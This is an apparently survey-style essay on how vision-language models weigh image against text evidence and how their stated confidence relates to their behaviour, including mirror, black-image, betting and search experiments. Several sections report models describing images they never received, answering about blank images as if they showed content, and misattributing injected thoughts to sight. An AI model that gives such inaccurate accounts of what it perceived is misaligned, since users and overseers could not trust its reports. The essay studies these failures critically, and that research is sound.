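Barua and colleagues tested the formula on 1,000 scanned documents, 1,000 everyday photographs and 765 real-world scenes. They fitted the weights on versions in which at most one source was degraded, then predicted preferences for new items in which both were. In the table, R² measures how accurate the predictions were, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The weights are averages over the three kinds of image, and the last column gives the range of the text weight divided by the sight weight.

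| Model | R² | Text weight | Sight weight | Text-to-sight ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 1.06 to 1.45 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.68 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.96 to 1.27 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.56 to 0.65 |

Two alternative rules fit worse. Using only the source that made the model surer lowered R² by 0.22 to 0.35, which is good evidence that these models combine the sources. Setting both weights to 1 lowered it by 0.14 to 0.32. Letting the effect of the text depend on the strength of the image evidence added almost nothing, so assuming independence reduces accuracy only a little.

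The weights also carried over to new kinds of degradation. Barua and colleagues blacked out parts of the images and rewrote the passages to support their answers less and less. In one item, the image shows a skier wearing Fischer skis, while successive versions of the passage mention a clearly visible Rossignol logo, a partly legible one, and then only a well-known French brand. Weights from the blur experiment predicted the new preferences about as well as weights fitted to those preferences, with R² within 0.021. Refitting the weights changed the text-to-sight ratio by less than 10% for every model and dataset, including three larger models.

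The ratios are more trustworthy than the separate weights, because noise in the measured evidence pulls fitted weights towards zero. When Barua and colleagues averaged over items before fitting, GLM's sight weight on everyday photographs rose from 0.77 to 1.08, but its ratio only changed from 0.62 to 0.61. Qwen2.5-VL's ratio on real-world scenes was less stable, falling from 1.44 to 1.09.

These preferences were all measured from the probabilities that models assigned to two given answers. When the models reasoned freely and then picked one of the two, their choices matched the measured preference 75% to 82% of the time. These figures exclude the roughly one quarter of cases in which a model changed its answer when the options swapped letters.

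### "Blind faith in text"

These results change the interpretation of an earlier finding. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked ten models questions about images, accompanied by correct, false or irrelevant text, and warned them that the text might contain errors. False text still misled many of them. It reduced LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on everyday photographs from 79% to 29%. Of the model's answers that matched either the image or the false text, 86% matched the text. The figure was 83% for Claude Haiku, 27% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude Sonnet. Deng and colleagues called this tendency "blind faith in text" and suggested that it arises because models train on far more text than images.

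Counting how often a model follows the text cannot show that it overweights text, however, because the passages may be stronger evidence than the images. In the study by Barua and colleagues, the average text evidence in undamaged inputs was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the average image evidence for every model and every kind of image. This is unsurprising, since the passage contains the answer in words, while the model has to work it out from the image.

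On real-world scenes, Qwen3.5's average text evidence was +4.8, its average image evidence was −1.7 and its prior was −0.1. With weights of 0.48 for text and 0.71 for images, the formula gives a preference of about +1.0, or a 73% chance of following the text. The model gave image evidence about one and a half times as much weight as text evidence, but the text evidence was so much stronger that counting answers alone would suggest it trusted text over sight. On scanned documents, the images provided relatively more evidence, and the model leaned slightly towards them.

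Even Deng and colleagues' evidence cast doubt on the term "blind". They found that models followed the image when they were confident given the image alone but not given the text alone. But Barua and colleagues did not test the LLaVA models, which produced some of the most extreme results, so those models might still overweight text.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, had already used a different measure to separate a model's bias from the difficulty of each source. They measured how much surer a model has to be of the text than of the image before it follows each half the time. LLaVA models were neutral or leaned towards text, whereas Qwen models followed the image even when they were somewhat surer of the text. The Qwen models included Qwen2.5-VL. In the table above, its 3-billion-parameter version gives text slightly to clearly more weight, and its 7-billion-parameter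 version has ratios close to 1. So the source a model is found to favour can depend on the version and on how the researchers define bias.

### Comparison with an ideal observer

Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, estimated weights with nearly the same formula and did test LLaVA models. Their 2,000 questions are about objects, colours and positions in photographs. For the conflict test, they used a document containing a false but plausible claim, such as that a red bus is blue. To measure the text evidence, they paired the document with a blank grey image. They also presented each pair of options in both orders, which let them estimate the measurement noise and correct the weights for it.

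| Model | Text weight | Sight weight | Text-to-sight ratio | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.680 | 34.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.937 | 47.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.78 | 0.63 | 1.229 | 62.3% |
| LLaVA-0.5B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 1.322 | 71.4% |

LLaVA-1.6 is another name for LLaVA-NeXT, so in this family at least, "blind faith in text" is partly due to the weights. An ideal observer would have both weights near 1, but no model did.

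The last column gives the share of correct answers that a model replaced with the document's claim when that claim was false. The models had first answered with a correct document available, so some of these answers may never have depended on the image. An ideal observer would also give up a correct answer if the false text were stronger evidence than the picture, so not every change is a mistake in weighing. The models with higher text-to-sight ratios abandoned more correct answers, but four models are too few to establish a general relation.

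A model that appears to follow the text may sometimes just be favouring a particular answer, so Basavaraj and Chandel matched each item with its reverse. If one item has a red bus and a document that calls it blue, its partner has a blue bus and a document that calls it red. A model that follows the text answers "blue" and then "red", while one that follows the image answers "red" and then "blue". A model that answers "red" both times has followed the image once and the text once. Models gave the same answer to both items in 28% to 41% of pairs, depending on the model. InternVL3 followed the text in both items in 15% of pairs, compared with 56% for LLaVA-0.5B.

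Basavaraj and Chandel attribute the repeated answers to a preference for certain concepts. Differences between the photographs could also produce them. If the red bus is easy to see and the blue one is half hidden, a model with no preference for red could follow the image in one case and the text in the other. Either way, testing with only half of each pair would give misleading results.

Three of the four models ran in quantised form, with their parameters rounded to 4 bits to save memory. Basavaraj and Chandel did not compare them with the full-precision versions, so the rounding may have altered how much weight they gave to sight. All four are also small. The only larger model Basavaraj and Chandel include for comparison, Gemini 3.8 Flash, abandoned 34.1% of its correct answers on 500 of the items, about as many as InternVL3. Google's interface does not give the probabilities needed to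 estimate how much weight Gemini gives to sight. In the study by Barua and colleagues, the larger Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma3 models gave relatively more weight to sight than the smaller ones, while Qwen3.5 hardly changed with size.

Giving more weight to the image does not always improve accuracy. Basavaraj and Chandel replaced a model's answer with the answer it gave from the image alone whenever the two disagreed. Accuracy rose by 19 to 44 percentage points when the document was false, but fell by 47 to 53 points when the document was correct and the image was heavily blurred.

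### Whether a weight describes each answer

A weight of 0.3 on sight could mean that a model gives the image a small influence on every answer, or that it relies on the image 30% of the time and copies the text otherwise. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, could distinguish between these because the models they tested answered with numbers. Six models estimated the position of a marker on a line from 0 to 1, using an image and a sentence that gave a range for the position, such as 0.4 to 0.6. Xie and Alanwar blurred the marker or widened the range and compared each model's weights with the optimal weights, as Ernst and Banks had done for people.

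All six models gave the image more weight when it was relatively more reliable, but they adjusted too little. When the best weight on the image rose by 0.10, the models' own weight rose by only 0.01 to 0.08. Between 39% and 78% of their answers exactly matched the midpoint of the interval in the sentence. The models therefore copied the text on many questions, and their intermediate weights were averages over questions. Barua and colleagues' models do seem to combine sources on single items, since a rule that ignored the weaker source predicted their preferences much less well. However, a model whose preferences reflect both sources can still give an answer that follows only one.

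A model that interprets images or text accurately may still weight them poorly when it combines them. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) tested nine models on cue combination in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*. GPT-5 Mini was perfectly accurate with text but combined text and images inefficiently.

### Images that contradict memory

An image can also conflict with what a model learned in training. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (*When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, 2025) showed models pictures of absurd scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and had them complete sentences like "The wolf is howling at the". LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78% without the picture and 17% with it, while "sun" rose to 26%. Across about 430 scenes per model, the common-sense word remained more probable than the word that fitted the picture in only 27% of cases for LLaVA-NeXT and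 24% for Gemma3-12B.

Ortu and colleagues traced the outcome to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the input to another. They picked 20 heads that favoured the picture and 20 that favoured common knowledge. Strengthening one group while weakening the other could raise LLaVA-NeXT's share of common-sense answers to 74% or lower it to 16%. Reducing the picture-favouring heads' attention to the image did not affect accuracy on a separate test of which objects were present. An experimenter can therefore change how much a model relies on a surprising image without noticeably harming its ability to recognise objects, which supports treating the weight a model gives to visual evidence as separate from the evidence itself.

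Models' memory of an object's usual colour still influences their answers. Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs, for instance making a banana purple, and asked for the colour of "the banana" or of "the object". Naming the banana made models 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to give the colour in the picture. In five of the six models, memory had relatively more influence as the colours faded, as expected if a weaker image provides less evidence. But predictions made by combining memory and image with Bayes' rule failed a basic check, so the formula that works for passages may not work for memory.

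### Whether the weight is trust in sight

Blurring an image reduces the evidence a model gets from it, but the weight the model gives to sight stays fairly stable for a given model and dataset. The weight is therefore a better candidate for trust in sight in general, while the evidence resembles confidence about a single image.

The weight measures whether a model relies on sight more or less when text is present than its image-only answers imply, so a weight of 1 does not mean full trust. The birdwatcher who is right 80% of the time and knows it should treat her sighting as evidence of strength log (0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4. If she came to trust her eyes less, that number would shrink, but its weight would still be 1. Likewise, a model might show distrust of its sight by being unsure whenever it has only an image, and its weight could still be 1.

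The weight a model gives to what it sees is also relative to a competing source. LLaVA-NeXT usually followed a false passage over the image, but it usually followed the image over its own memory. The evidence differed between those experiments, so they do not prove that the weights differed, but neither result alone would justify saying that the model trusts or distrusts its sight. Even the ratio of text weight to sight weight is ambiguous, because it also depends on how a model treats text. Qwen3.5 and Qwen2.5-VL differ far more in their text weights (0.48 and 0.84) than in their sight weights (0.76 and 0.65), so most of the difference between their ratios comes from the text weights.

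Sight weights also vary between datasets, which is a problem if sight is supposed to be one faculty. GLM's sight weight was 0.93 on scanned documents and 0.77 on everyday photographs. This might be reasonable, since a person can trust their reading more than their judgement of scenes. In each of the four main models, the sight weight was higher on the kinds of image for which the model more often favoured the intended answer from the image alone, as expected if the weights reflected accuracy. But measurement noise could produce the same pattern, and in Gemma3 the differences nearly vanish when the fit uses averages. The pattern also does not hold between models, since GLM had the highest average sight weight but not the highest accuracy.

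A model may give weight to what it sees because of how it was trained, without any view about whether sight is reliable. Xie and Alanwar found a training effect of this kind in a model that controls a simulated robot arm. Where only the instruction indicated which task to do, the model did the instructed task 97% of the time. In other scenes, the layout had always indicated the task during training. When the researchers gave an instruction for a different object in those scenes, the model followed it at most 1% of the time. It had probably learned to ignore instructions there because it never needed them, and it could learn this without any opinion about whether instructions are reliable. A second robot model, trained differently, followed 28% of such instructions.

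Further training can also change how models treat images. Deng and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 examples, some with misleading text, and its accuracy when given false text rose from 29% to 71%. They did not measure how much weight it gave to images and text, so it may have learned to rely more on images, to discount text or to extract more from images. Telling a model to rely more on images had a much smaller effect. Qwen2-VL-7B gave the answer supported by the text in 16.8% of conflicts when told to focus on the text, and in 14.2% when told to focus on the image.

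The weight a model gives to sight, like the birdwatcher's reliance on her eyes, would be better evidence of a commitment if it changed when the model learned how accurate it had been. A researcher could show a model that it had misread its last ten images, then check whether it gave less weight to sight while the evidence from each new image stayed the same. These studies varied the quality of the images and the text but did not give the models this feedback.

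## What models say about their own sight

The weight a model gives to images shows how it uses them, but few studies also record the model's own reports of what it sees. One that does gives a model a false description of itself and a mirror whose reflection contradicts that description.

### A mirror and a false description

Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR on the Wall*, had eight vision-language models each control a simulated robot in a room with an unlabelled mirror and three coloured cubes. The robot's camera never shows the robot's body, so the model can see the body's colour only in the mirror. At each step, the model sees the current view, chooses a movement and can say what colour it thinks its body is. It has 100 steps to reach the cube of that colour and end the episode. In one version, the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) opens by telling the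 model that it is a robot and misstating its colour, but the task still tells the model to use the mirror.

Each model played 21 episodes of each version. The table gives results for five of them.

| Model | Right cube, no false colour | Right cube, false colour | Named right colour at least once, false colour | Episodes ended, false colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 0.524 | 0.524 | 0.619 | 21 |
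| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.714 | 0.429 | 0.714 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.429 | 0.381 | 0.810 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.429 | 0.333 | 0.952 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.905 | 0.143 | 0.286 | 20 |

A random choice of cube would be correct a third of the time. The false colour made no difference to GPT 5.1's success rate, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct choices fell from 19 to three, although the mirror came into view in every episode.

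Gemini 2.5 Flash has the widest gap between words and actions. It named the right colour at some point in 20 episodes but chose the right cube in only seven. It chose a wrong cube in eight episodes and ran out of steps in the other six. Running out of steps doesn't contradict anything the model said, so only the eight wrong choices could be real conflicts. The model had named the right colour in at least seven of those.

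Even those seven may overstate the conflict, because naming the right colour once, at any step, is enough to count. When Ziliotto and colleagues removed the mirror, Claude still named the right colour at least once in 16 of 21 episodes, although nothing showed it the colour. A stricter test would compare the last colour a model named with the cube it chose.

What Claude said and what it chose were mostly wrong in the same episodes. In eight episodes it named a wrong colour before the mirror came into view, and in only one of those did it name the right colour afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the right colour afterwards in all 11 of its such episodes. Claude may have distrusted the reflection, or it may have treated the system prompt as an instruction to obey, in which case its behaviour would be little evidence of how far it trusts its sight.

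### Answering questions about a black image

A model that answers wrongly about an image may have missed something in it, or may have detected it and answered as if it hadn't. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, separate these cases by replacing the image with a black rectangle and applying three tests in order.

The first test measures how much the black image raises the per-token probability of statements such as "The image is completely black." If none becomes at least 4.5 times as probable, the model is counted as having failed to register the image. The second test measures how much the black image changes the probabilities of the tokens in the model's reply. If they hardly change, the model was answering from the question alone. The third test checks whether the model answers or refuses.

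Hong and Quan ran the tests on nine open models with 1,000 questions each.

| Black image registered? | Reply depends on the image? | What the model does | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not tested | Not tested | 5.6% |
| Yes | No | Not tested | 18.6% |
| Yes | Yes | Answers anyway | 28.1% |
| Yes | Yes | Refuses | 47.8% |

Hong and Quan call the third outcome "visual sycophancy", though no user pressed the models for an answer and the label does not imply that the models were seeking approval. Earlier versions of the paper put its share at 75.9%, but they withdrew that figure because their test had counted many explicit refusals as answers.

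Results varied widely between models. The two Qwen3-VL models refused in 93% and 98% of cases, while Pixtral-12B registered the black image but answered anyway in 72%. Molmo2-4B accounted for 86% of all failures to register it. Greater size did not help within a generation, as the share of "sycophantic" answers rose from 25.5% in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to 40.1% in the 72-billion-parameter version.

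Two people who did not know the labels also read a sample of the replies. Of 25 replies in the "sycophancy" group on which they agreed, 20 gave a direct answer with no sign that anything was wrong with the image. The models had become more likely to call the image black, but they didn't. This is a weaker claim than saying the models knew the image was black and kept quiet, because a statement can become several times as probable and still be very improbable. The 28.1% also depends on where Hong and Quan set the cut-off in the second test. Other reasonable cut-offs give figures from 14.7% to 35.8%.

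*MIRAGE* (2026) reports that models describe images they never received, and that these descriptions are not noticeably different from descriptions of real images. A fluent description is therefore poor evidence that a model saw an image. The training method in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) eliminated invented answers about blank images, but the trained models still answered some questions when given the wrong image from the right field, and they declined some questions about valid images.

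### Telling sight from thought

Models can also misreport where their information came from. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) told a model that an experimenter might inject a "thought", separate from the image. They then added the activation pattern for a concept such as "dog" while the model was writing its reply. The model had to name the main object it saw, say whether a thought had been injected, and name the thought.

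Of the six models, only Gemma-3-27B showed a clear ability to do this. With a plain grey image, it correctly reported the concept as a thought rather than something it saw in 35% of trials, and it falsely reported an injection in only three of 972 trials without one. But in 23% of trials with an injection, it said it saw the concept in the grey image, and doubling the injection's strength raised this to 51%. When the image showed a real object, correct reports of the thought fell to 3%. So even the best of these models can sincerely (if that word applies to a model) report seeing something that came from elsewhere in its processing. Asking a model how well it sees assumes that it can tell which information came from the image.

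### Stated confidence as images get worse

If stated confidence reflected how well a model sees, it would fall as the image deteriorates. Ferdous (2026) tested this in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, using 100 photographs of food, each with four possible names. The study degraded the photographs in six ways, such as blur, glare and darkness, at three levels, and compared the confidence a model stated with the average probability of the tokens in its answer.

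Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence was between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. In the darkest photographs its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below chance, but its stated confidence was still 0.87. Its token probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better than its stated confidence in most conditions. With the strongest motion blur, the AUROC was 0.96 for token probabilities and 0.57 for stated confidence. These comparisons rest on few errors, though, with only seven under the strongest blur and one on the undamaged photographs. In the darkest photographs, where there were plenty of errors, the token probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.62 and their average had barely fallen. The title's claim that such models know when they are wrong therefore fails in the condition where that knowledge would be most useful.

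Other work finds the same insensitivity without asking models to state their confidence as a number. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) added noise to the parts of images that contained the key information. Accuracy fell sharply, but confidence, computed from token probabilities, barely changed. *MedQ-Deg* (2026) reports that models become more overconfident as the quality of medical images declines.

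### Separate scores for vision and reasoning

A single confidence score cannot show whether a model doubts what it saw or what it concluded. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, train models to describe the image, reason about it, and then give one score for each step. They combine the two with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower score. A vision score of 0.9 and a reasoning score of 0.3 give

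2 × 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.45.

Training the vision score requires some measure of how well the model saw, and Xiao and colleagues had no labels for whether its descriptions were right. They used

visual certainty = log D − log H.

D measures how much the model's token probabilities change when random masks hide 80% of the image, and H measures how widely those probabilities are spread across tokens as the model writes the description. The training rewards the model for stating high vision confidence when D is high, meaning the description depends heavily on the image, and H is low. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the calibration error of the combined score fell from 0.421 to 0.098, averaged over 13 benchmarks.

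This is the only training method described here that ties what a model says about its sight to how much it uses the image. But a model can depend heavily on an image and still misread it. Xiao and colleagues also rescale visual certainty relative to the other replies in the same training batch, which centres the target near one half, so a model with excellent sight and one with poor sight would get about the same average target. The vision score could then rank images by how well the model saw them without predicting how often it reads images correctly.

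Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested whether such scores depend on what the model has written. They replaced the description, the reasoning or the answer with a different version, kept the image and the rest of the text the same, and compared the distributions of confidence before and after. Their measure of the difference runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and they count anything up to 0.1 as almost no change.

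Before calibration training, Qwen3-VL-4B gave one overall score, and replacing the description barely changed it in about 40% of comparisons. After training with Xiao and colleagues' method, the model gave separate vision and reasoning scores, and Yang and colleagues averaged the changes in the two. When the description was replaced, this average change was very small in 82% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the benchmark. Replacing the reasoning had more effect, but the share of comparisons with almost no change still rose after training, from about 20% to between 34% and 48%. Because of the averaging, these results do not show how much the vision score changed on its own.

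A replacement description can be as good as the original, in which case confidence should not change. Yang and colleagues therefore also compared correct versions with copies containing one error, such as a wrong count in the description or a slip in the arithmetic. On a scale of 0 to 100, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model was on average 5.9 points more confident in the correct versions, and the trained one 5.3 points. Errors in the description had the least effect. When the researchers hid everything the trained model had written, its confidence rose slightly.

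Since the image was always available, the trained model might have judged how well it could see from the image itself and ignored its own description. That could be a sensible way to estimate how hard an image is, and it would help explain the good calibration. But such a score could not warn a user that a particular description contains a mistake. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model could achieve low calibration error just by learning how often it is right at each level of question difficulty.

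*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) shows that internal measures of a model's confidence can change while its answer stays the same.

### Confidence in simple visual judgements

Models can still act on varying degrees of confidence in what they see, at least in simple tasks. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had models judge which of two noise patches had the higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, and whether a shape was more angular or more round. They measured confidence by the log-odds between the two answers rather than by asking the models how sure they were.

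In experiments of this kind, a standard account of human and animal judgement treats the evidence on each trial as the true difference plus noise. The observer chooses by the sign of the evidence, and confidence grows with its distance from zero. Confidence should therefore rise with the true difference on right answers and fall on wrong ones. It falls on wrong answers because, when the true difference is large, noise large enough to cause an error is rarely much larger than it needs to be. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the evidence on wrong answers lies on average 0.53 past zero when the true difference is 1, but only 0.28 past zero when the true difference is 3.

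A model gives identical probabilities for identical images, so Kumaran and colleagues varied irrelevant details, such as the exact noise pattern, as a substitute for the noise. Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed the predicted pattern in all three tasks. Gemma 3 12B showed it in two, but in the contrast task its confidence on wrong answers stayed flat. Among images with equally large contrast differences, Qwen was also right more often when its confidence was higher, so its confidence reflected more than the difficulty of the image.

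Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Qwen acts on this confidence, using only the contrast task. They showed it the image and its earlier answer, and told it to withhold the answer unless it had at least a 60% chance of being right. They chose this wording because more permissive prompts made Qwen give nearly every answer and stricter ones made it withhold nearly every answer. Qwen withheld 87.7% of its answers. Its confidence predicted which answers it withheld with an AUROC of 0.840, compared with 0.796 for the contrast difference, and combining the two raised the score only to 0.843. A rule that withheld the 87.7% of answers with the lowest confidence would have matched Qwen's decision on 91.6% of trials, while an unrelated rule that withheld the same share would match on about 78%.

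The answers Qwen gave were right 99.95% of the time, but the ones it withheld were right 91.2% of the time, far above the 60% in the instruction. Qwen withheld far too many answers, but it was good at choosing which ones to withhold, which shows that it distinguishes better from worse views of the patches. An observer who assumed that Qwen had applied the 60% literally would greatly underestimate its accuracy.

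The clean pattern also did not appear in more complex scenes. Kumaran and colleagues blurred pictures of coloured objects and asked Qwen and Gemini 3 Flash how many objects there were or whether one was present. The models' confidence still helped predict which answers were right, but their confidence in wrong answers did not fall as the images got clearer. The researchers point out that blur removes information without favouring either answer, so the standard account makes no clear prediction in this case.

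These results contrast with Qwen2-VL-2B's nearly constant stated confidence, but the models, tasks and measures all differ. Nobody asked the larger Qwen model to state its confidence in the contrast task, so it is unknown whether its stated confidence would have varied with its choices.

### An experiment to compare words with weights

No study seems to have measured both how much a model says it trusts its sight and how much weight it gives to sight relative to text, in the same model and on the same items. Xiao and colleagues come closest, but they measure how much a description depends on the image when there is no competing source.

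Such an experiment could use an open model and images sorted into groups, such as colours, street signs and small crowds, each at several levels of blur. In separate conversations, the researcher would ask the model how many of 100 such images it would read correctly, as Kim and Moon did for other visual tasks. Barua and colleagues' method would then estimate how much weight the model gives to sight for each group. Each weight describes many images, so the comparison has to be between groups.

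A weight of 0.8 can't be compared directly with a prediction of 60 correct answers. Captions from sources of known accuracy would put both on the same scale, as companions of known accuracy did for the birdwatcher. The researcher could use images with two possible answers and tell the model, truthfully, that a caption's source is right 55%, 65%, 75% or 85% of the time. A model that expects to read 60% of blurred signs correctly should prefer the caption when the source is right more than 60% of the time. If it defers only to sources above 80%, it acts as if its sight were much better than it predicted. The researcher would first have to check that the source's accuracy affects the model's choices at all, since the small models in Moon's experiment barely used the probabilities they were given.

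Even if the two figures agreed, they might not come from a single estimate of the model's own sight, because the model could have learned separately to speak modestly about blurred images and to rely on them less. To test this, the researcher could tell the model how many images from one group it had misread, then repeat both measurements on new images from that group. Giving the model a matching report about another model's errors would show whether any mention of mistakes has the same effect. If the model's own record lowered both its prediction and the accuracy at which it defers, and the other model's record lowered neither, a single estimate would be the simplest explanation. If only the prediction changed, the model would have learned to describe its sight differently without relying on it less.

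## Whether bets, searches and replies to challenges match stated confidence

Pal and colleagues compared models' confidence with their behaviour on text tasks, a kind of comparison still missing for vision. They measured how sure seven models were of an answer or a forecast, then observed what the models did when they had to bet, when they could look the answer up, and when a user told them they were wrong. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open models Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small. They often acted irrationally given their measured confidence, a mismatch that Pal and colleagues call the action-belief gap. The measure of confidence varied with the experiment, and the challenge experiment did not use stated confidence.

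| Experiment | Stated | Answer-probability | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets | Seven models | Seven models | Not used |
| Search | Seven models | Seven models | Not used |
| Challenge | Not used | Seven models | Three open models |

### Betting against a market

Suppose a market sells, for m dollars, a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens. Someone who believes in the event to degree p and stakes a fraction f of their money on it ends up with 1 − f + f/m of that money if it happens, and 1 − f if it doesn't. With logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of one's money is worth the same, the best stake maximises

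p log(1 − f + f/m) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the betting rule, known to gamblers as the Kelly criterion:

f = (p − m) / (1 − m).

At a price m of 0.5 and a belief p of 0.8, the best bet is 60% of one's money on yes. If the belief is below the price, the best bet is on no, with a stake of (m − p) / m. With linear utility, under which every dollar is worth the same, the best bet is instead everything on the underpriced side. The best side is the same in both cases, so the side a model picks when it has to bet should not depend on how cautious it is, whereas a refusal to answer depends on both its confidence and its caution.

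Pal and colleagues first checked that the models could bet. They offered bets on a fair coin in a market that put the chance of heads at 25% or 75%, and told the models to assume linear or logarithmic utility. Six of the seven models picked the right side in all four versions, and Gemma picked the wrong side in two. GPT-4o and both Gemini models also staked exactly the right amount every time. The printed prompt includes an example with the wrong stake. For a belief of 0.15 and a price of 0.25, it gives the correct bet as $13.30 out of $100 on no, but the rule gives $40. This might have confused some models about how much to stake, though the example does pick the right side.

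The main experiment used 366 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, that opened after the models' training data ended. One asked whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027, to which the market gave a 45.4% chance. The models first gave their confidence without seeing the price. In the betting request, they were shown the price, told that the market might be wrong, and asked to form their own estimate and bet on it.

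For both stated and answer-probability confidence, most models' bets with logarithmic utility were further from the best bet than staking nothing would have been. No model bet on the right side more than 79% of the time by either measure, and the GPT models were on the wrong side more often than not. The sides the models picked under linear and logarithmic utility had a correlation of about 0.9, so they were not betting at random. They seem to have had some fairly stable basis for choosing a side, but it was not the confidence that Pal and colleagues measured.

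### Whether the price changed the belief

One objection is that the market price is itself evidence. A sensible forecaster who puts the probability at 0.8 and then sees a market price of 0.5 might move to 0.65. The confidence measured earlier would be out of date by the time of the bet.

But a belief of 0.65 at a price of 0.5 still means betting on yes, with a stake of 0.15 / 0.5, or 30%. This holds generally. If a model gives the price a weight of w and its old belief the rest, its new belief differs from the price by

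(1 − w)(p − m),

which has the same sign as p − m for any w below 1. With logarithmic utility the stake shrinks in the same proportion. Partial updating can therefore explain bets that are too small, but not bets on the wrong side.

A model that adopted the price completely would have no reason to prefer either side. Since the prompt requires a bet, it might pick one arbitrarily and be right about half the time. That could explain some of the low match rates, but not those below 50%.

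### Other explanations for bets on the wrong side

Measured confidence is noisy, and noise can reverse a bet when the belief is close to the price. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, asked four newer models or model versions for the same medical probabilities five times, and the answers had an average standard deviation of about 0.1. If the reported belief and the estimate behind the bet both vary by that much, independently, a model whose reported belief is 0.05 above the price will bet on the wrong side about 36% of the time. When the reported belief is 0.3 above the price, as in the example of a 0.8 belief and a 0.5 price, this should happen only about 2% of the time. Noise therefore explains reversals well only when the belief is near the price. Noise alone also cannot make bets match stated beliefs less than half the time.

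Stated forecasts are also not always consistent with each other. If a model says there is a 60% chance that a share will rise and a 50% chance that it won't, someone can sell it both tickets at those prices for $1.10, and only one will pay out $1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) reports that forecasts by the model GPT-OSS-120B, on 14 related questions for each of 100 combinations of a share and a day, allowed a guaranteed profit averaging 0.2% of the amount staked. That is too much to be due to rounding, but far too little to explain why a model would bet against an outcome when its stated probability is well above the price.

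Perhaps models bet on the outcome they think likelier and ignore the price. If an event is priced at 0.8 and a model gives it a probability of 0.7, the event is overpriced by the model's estimate, so the model should stake 12.5% of its money on no. A model that backs the likelier outcome would bet on yes. This habit would cause many errors if models' forecasts are usually less extreme than the market's, and the errors would be the same under both utilities. The coin toss could not have revealed the habit, because neither side of a fair coin is likelier. One could test the idea using only questions where the belief and the price are on opposite sides of 50%. Backing the likelier outcome is correct on those questions, so the habit would not lead models to bet on the wrong side. Pal and colleagues also describe models that bet against their own high-confidence predictions. If those models backed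 the outcome they thought unlikely, the habit does not explain their bets.

The change of context may matter too. When confidence was measured from answer probabilities, the models had to reply with a single letter, but when asked to bet they could reason first, so they may have reached a different forecast. Some models might also have copied the one worked example in the printed Metaculus prompt, which is a bet on yes. Comparing each bet with the estimate the model forms in the same reply would show whether the model changed its forecast or failed to act on it.

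Even a perfect match between a model's bets and its stated confidence would reveal little about its trust in its own faculties. The confidence is about a future event, and the model has already read in the prompt that the market may be wrong, so it can bet against the price without considering itself the better forecaster.

### Looking an answer up

The search experiment comes closer to measuring trust in a faculty, because the model chooses between its own memory and another source. Pal and colleagues asked each model 400 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and measured its confidence in its answers. In a separate conversation, they asked the same questions but let the model request a search that would give "reliably correct answers", and told it to search only if it was unsure.

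Models may differ in how unsure they have to be before they search, so Pal and colleagues looked only at whether a model searches less as its confidence rises. They sorted the questions into ten equal groups by confidence, found the share of each group that the model answered without searching, and computed the rank correlation between confidence and that share. The correlation is +1 if the share rises from each group to the next most confident one, and −1 if it falls each time.

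Most scores were positive but well below +1. They were close to 0 for Mistral with stated confidence and for Llama with answer-probability confidence. Some models did not always search, even when their measured confidence was near zero.

The score ignores the size of the effect, so a model whose search rate falls steadily from 90% to 10% gets the same +1 as one whose rate falls steadily from 5% to 4%. It is also calculated from only ten points. Even if confidence and searching were unrelated, the score would typically be about 0.33 above or below 0, so a modest score for a single model could be due to chance.

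### Standing by an answer

In the challenge experiment, the model answered a question and the user replied that the answer was wrong. Pal and colleagues recorded whether the model kept its answer, and scored the trend in the same way. The questions came from four sets: predicting the output of computer code, short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science (GPQA) and school mathematics. The table gives each model's average over the four sets.

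| Model | Answer-probability | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | |
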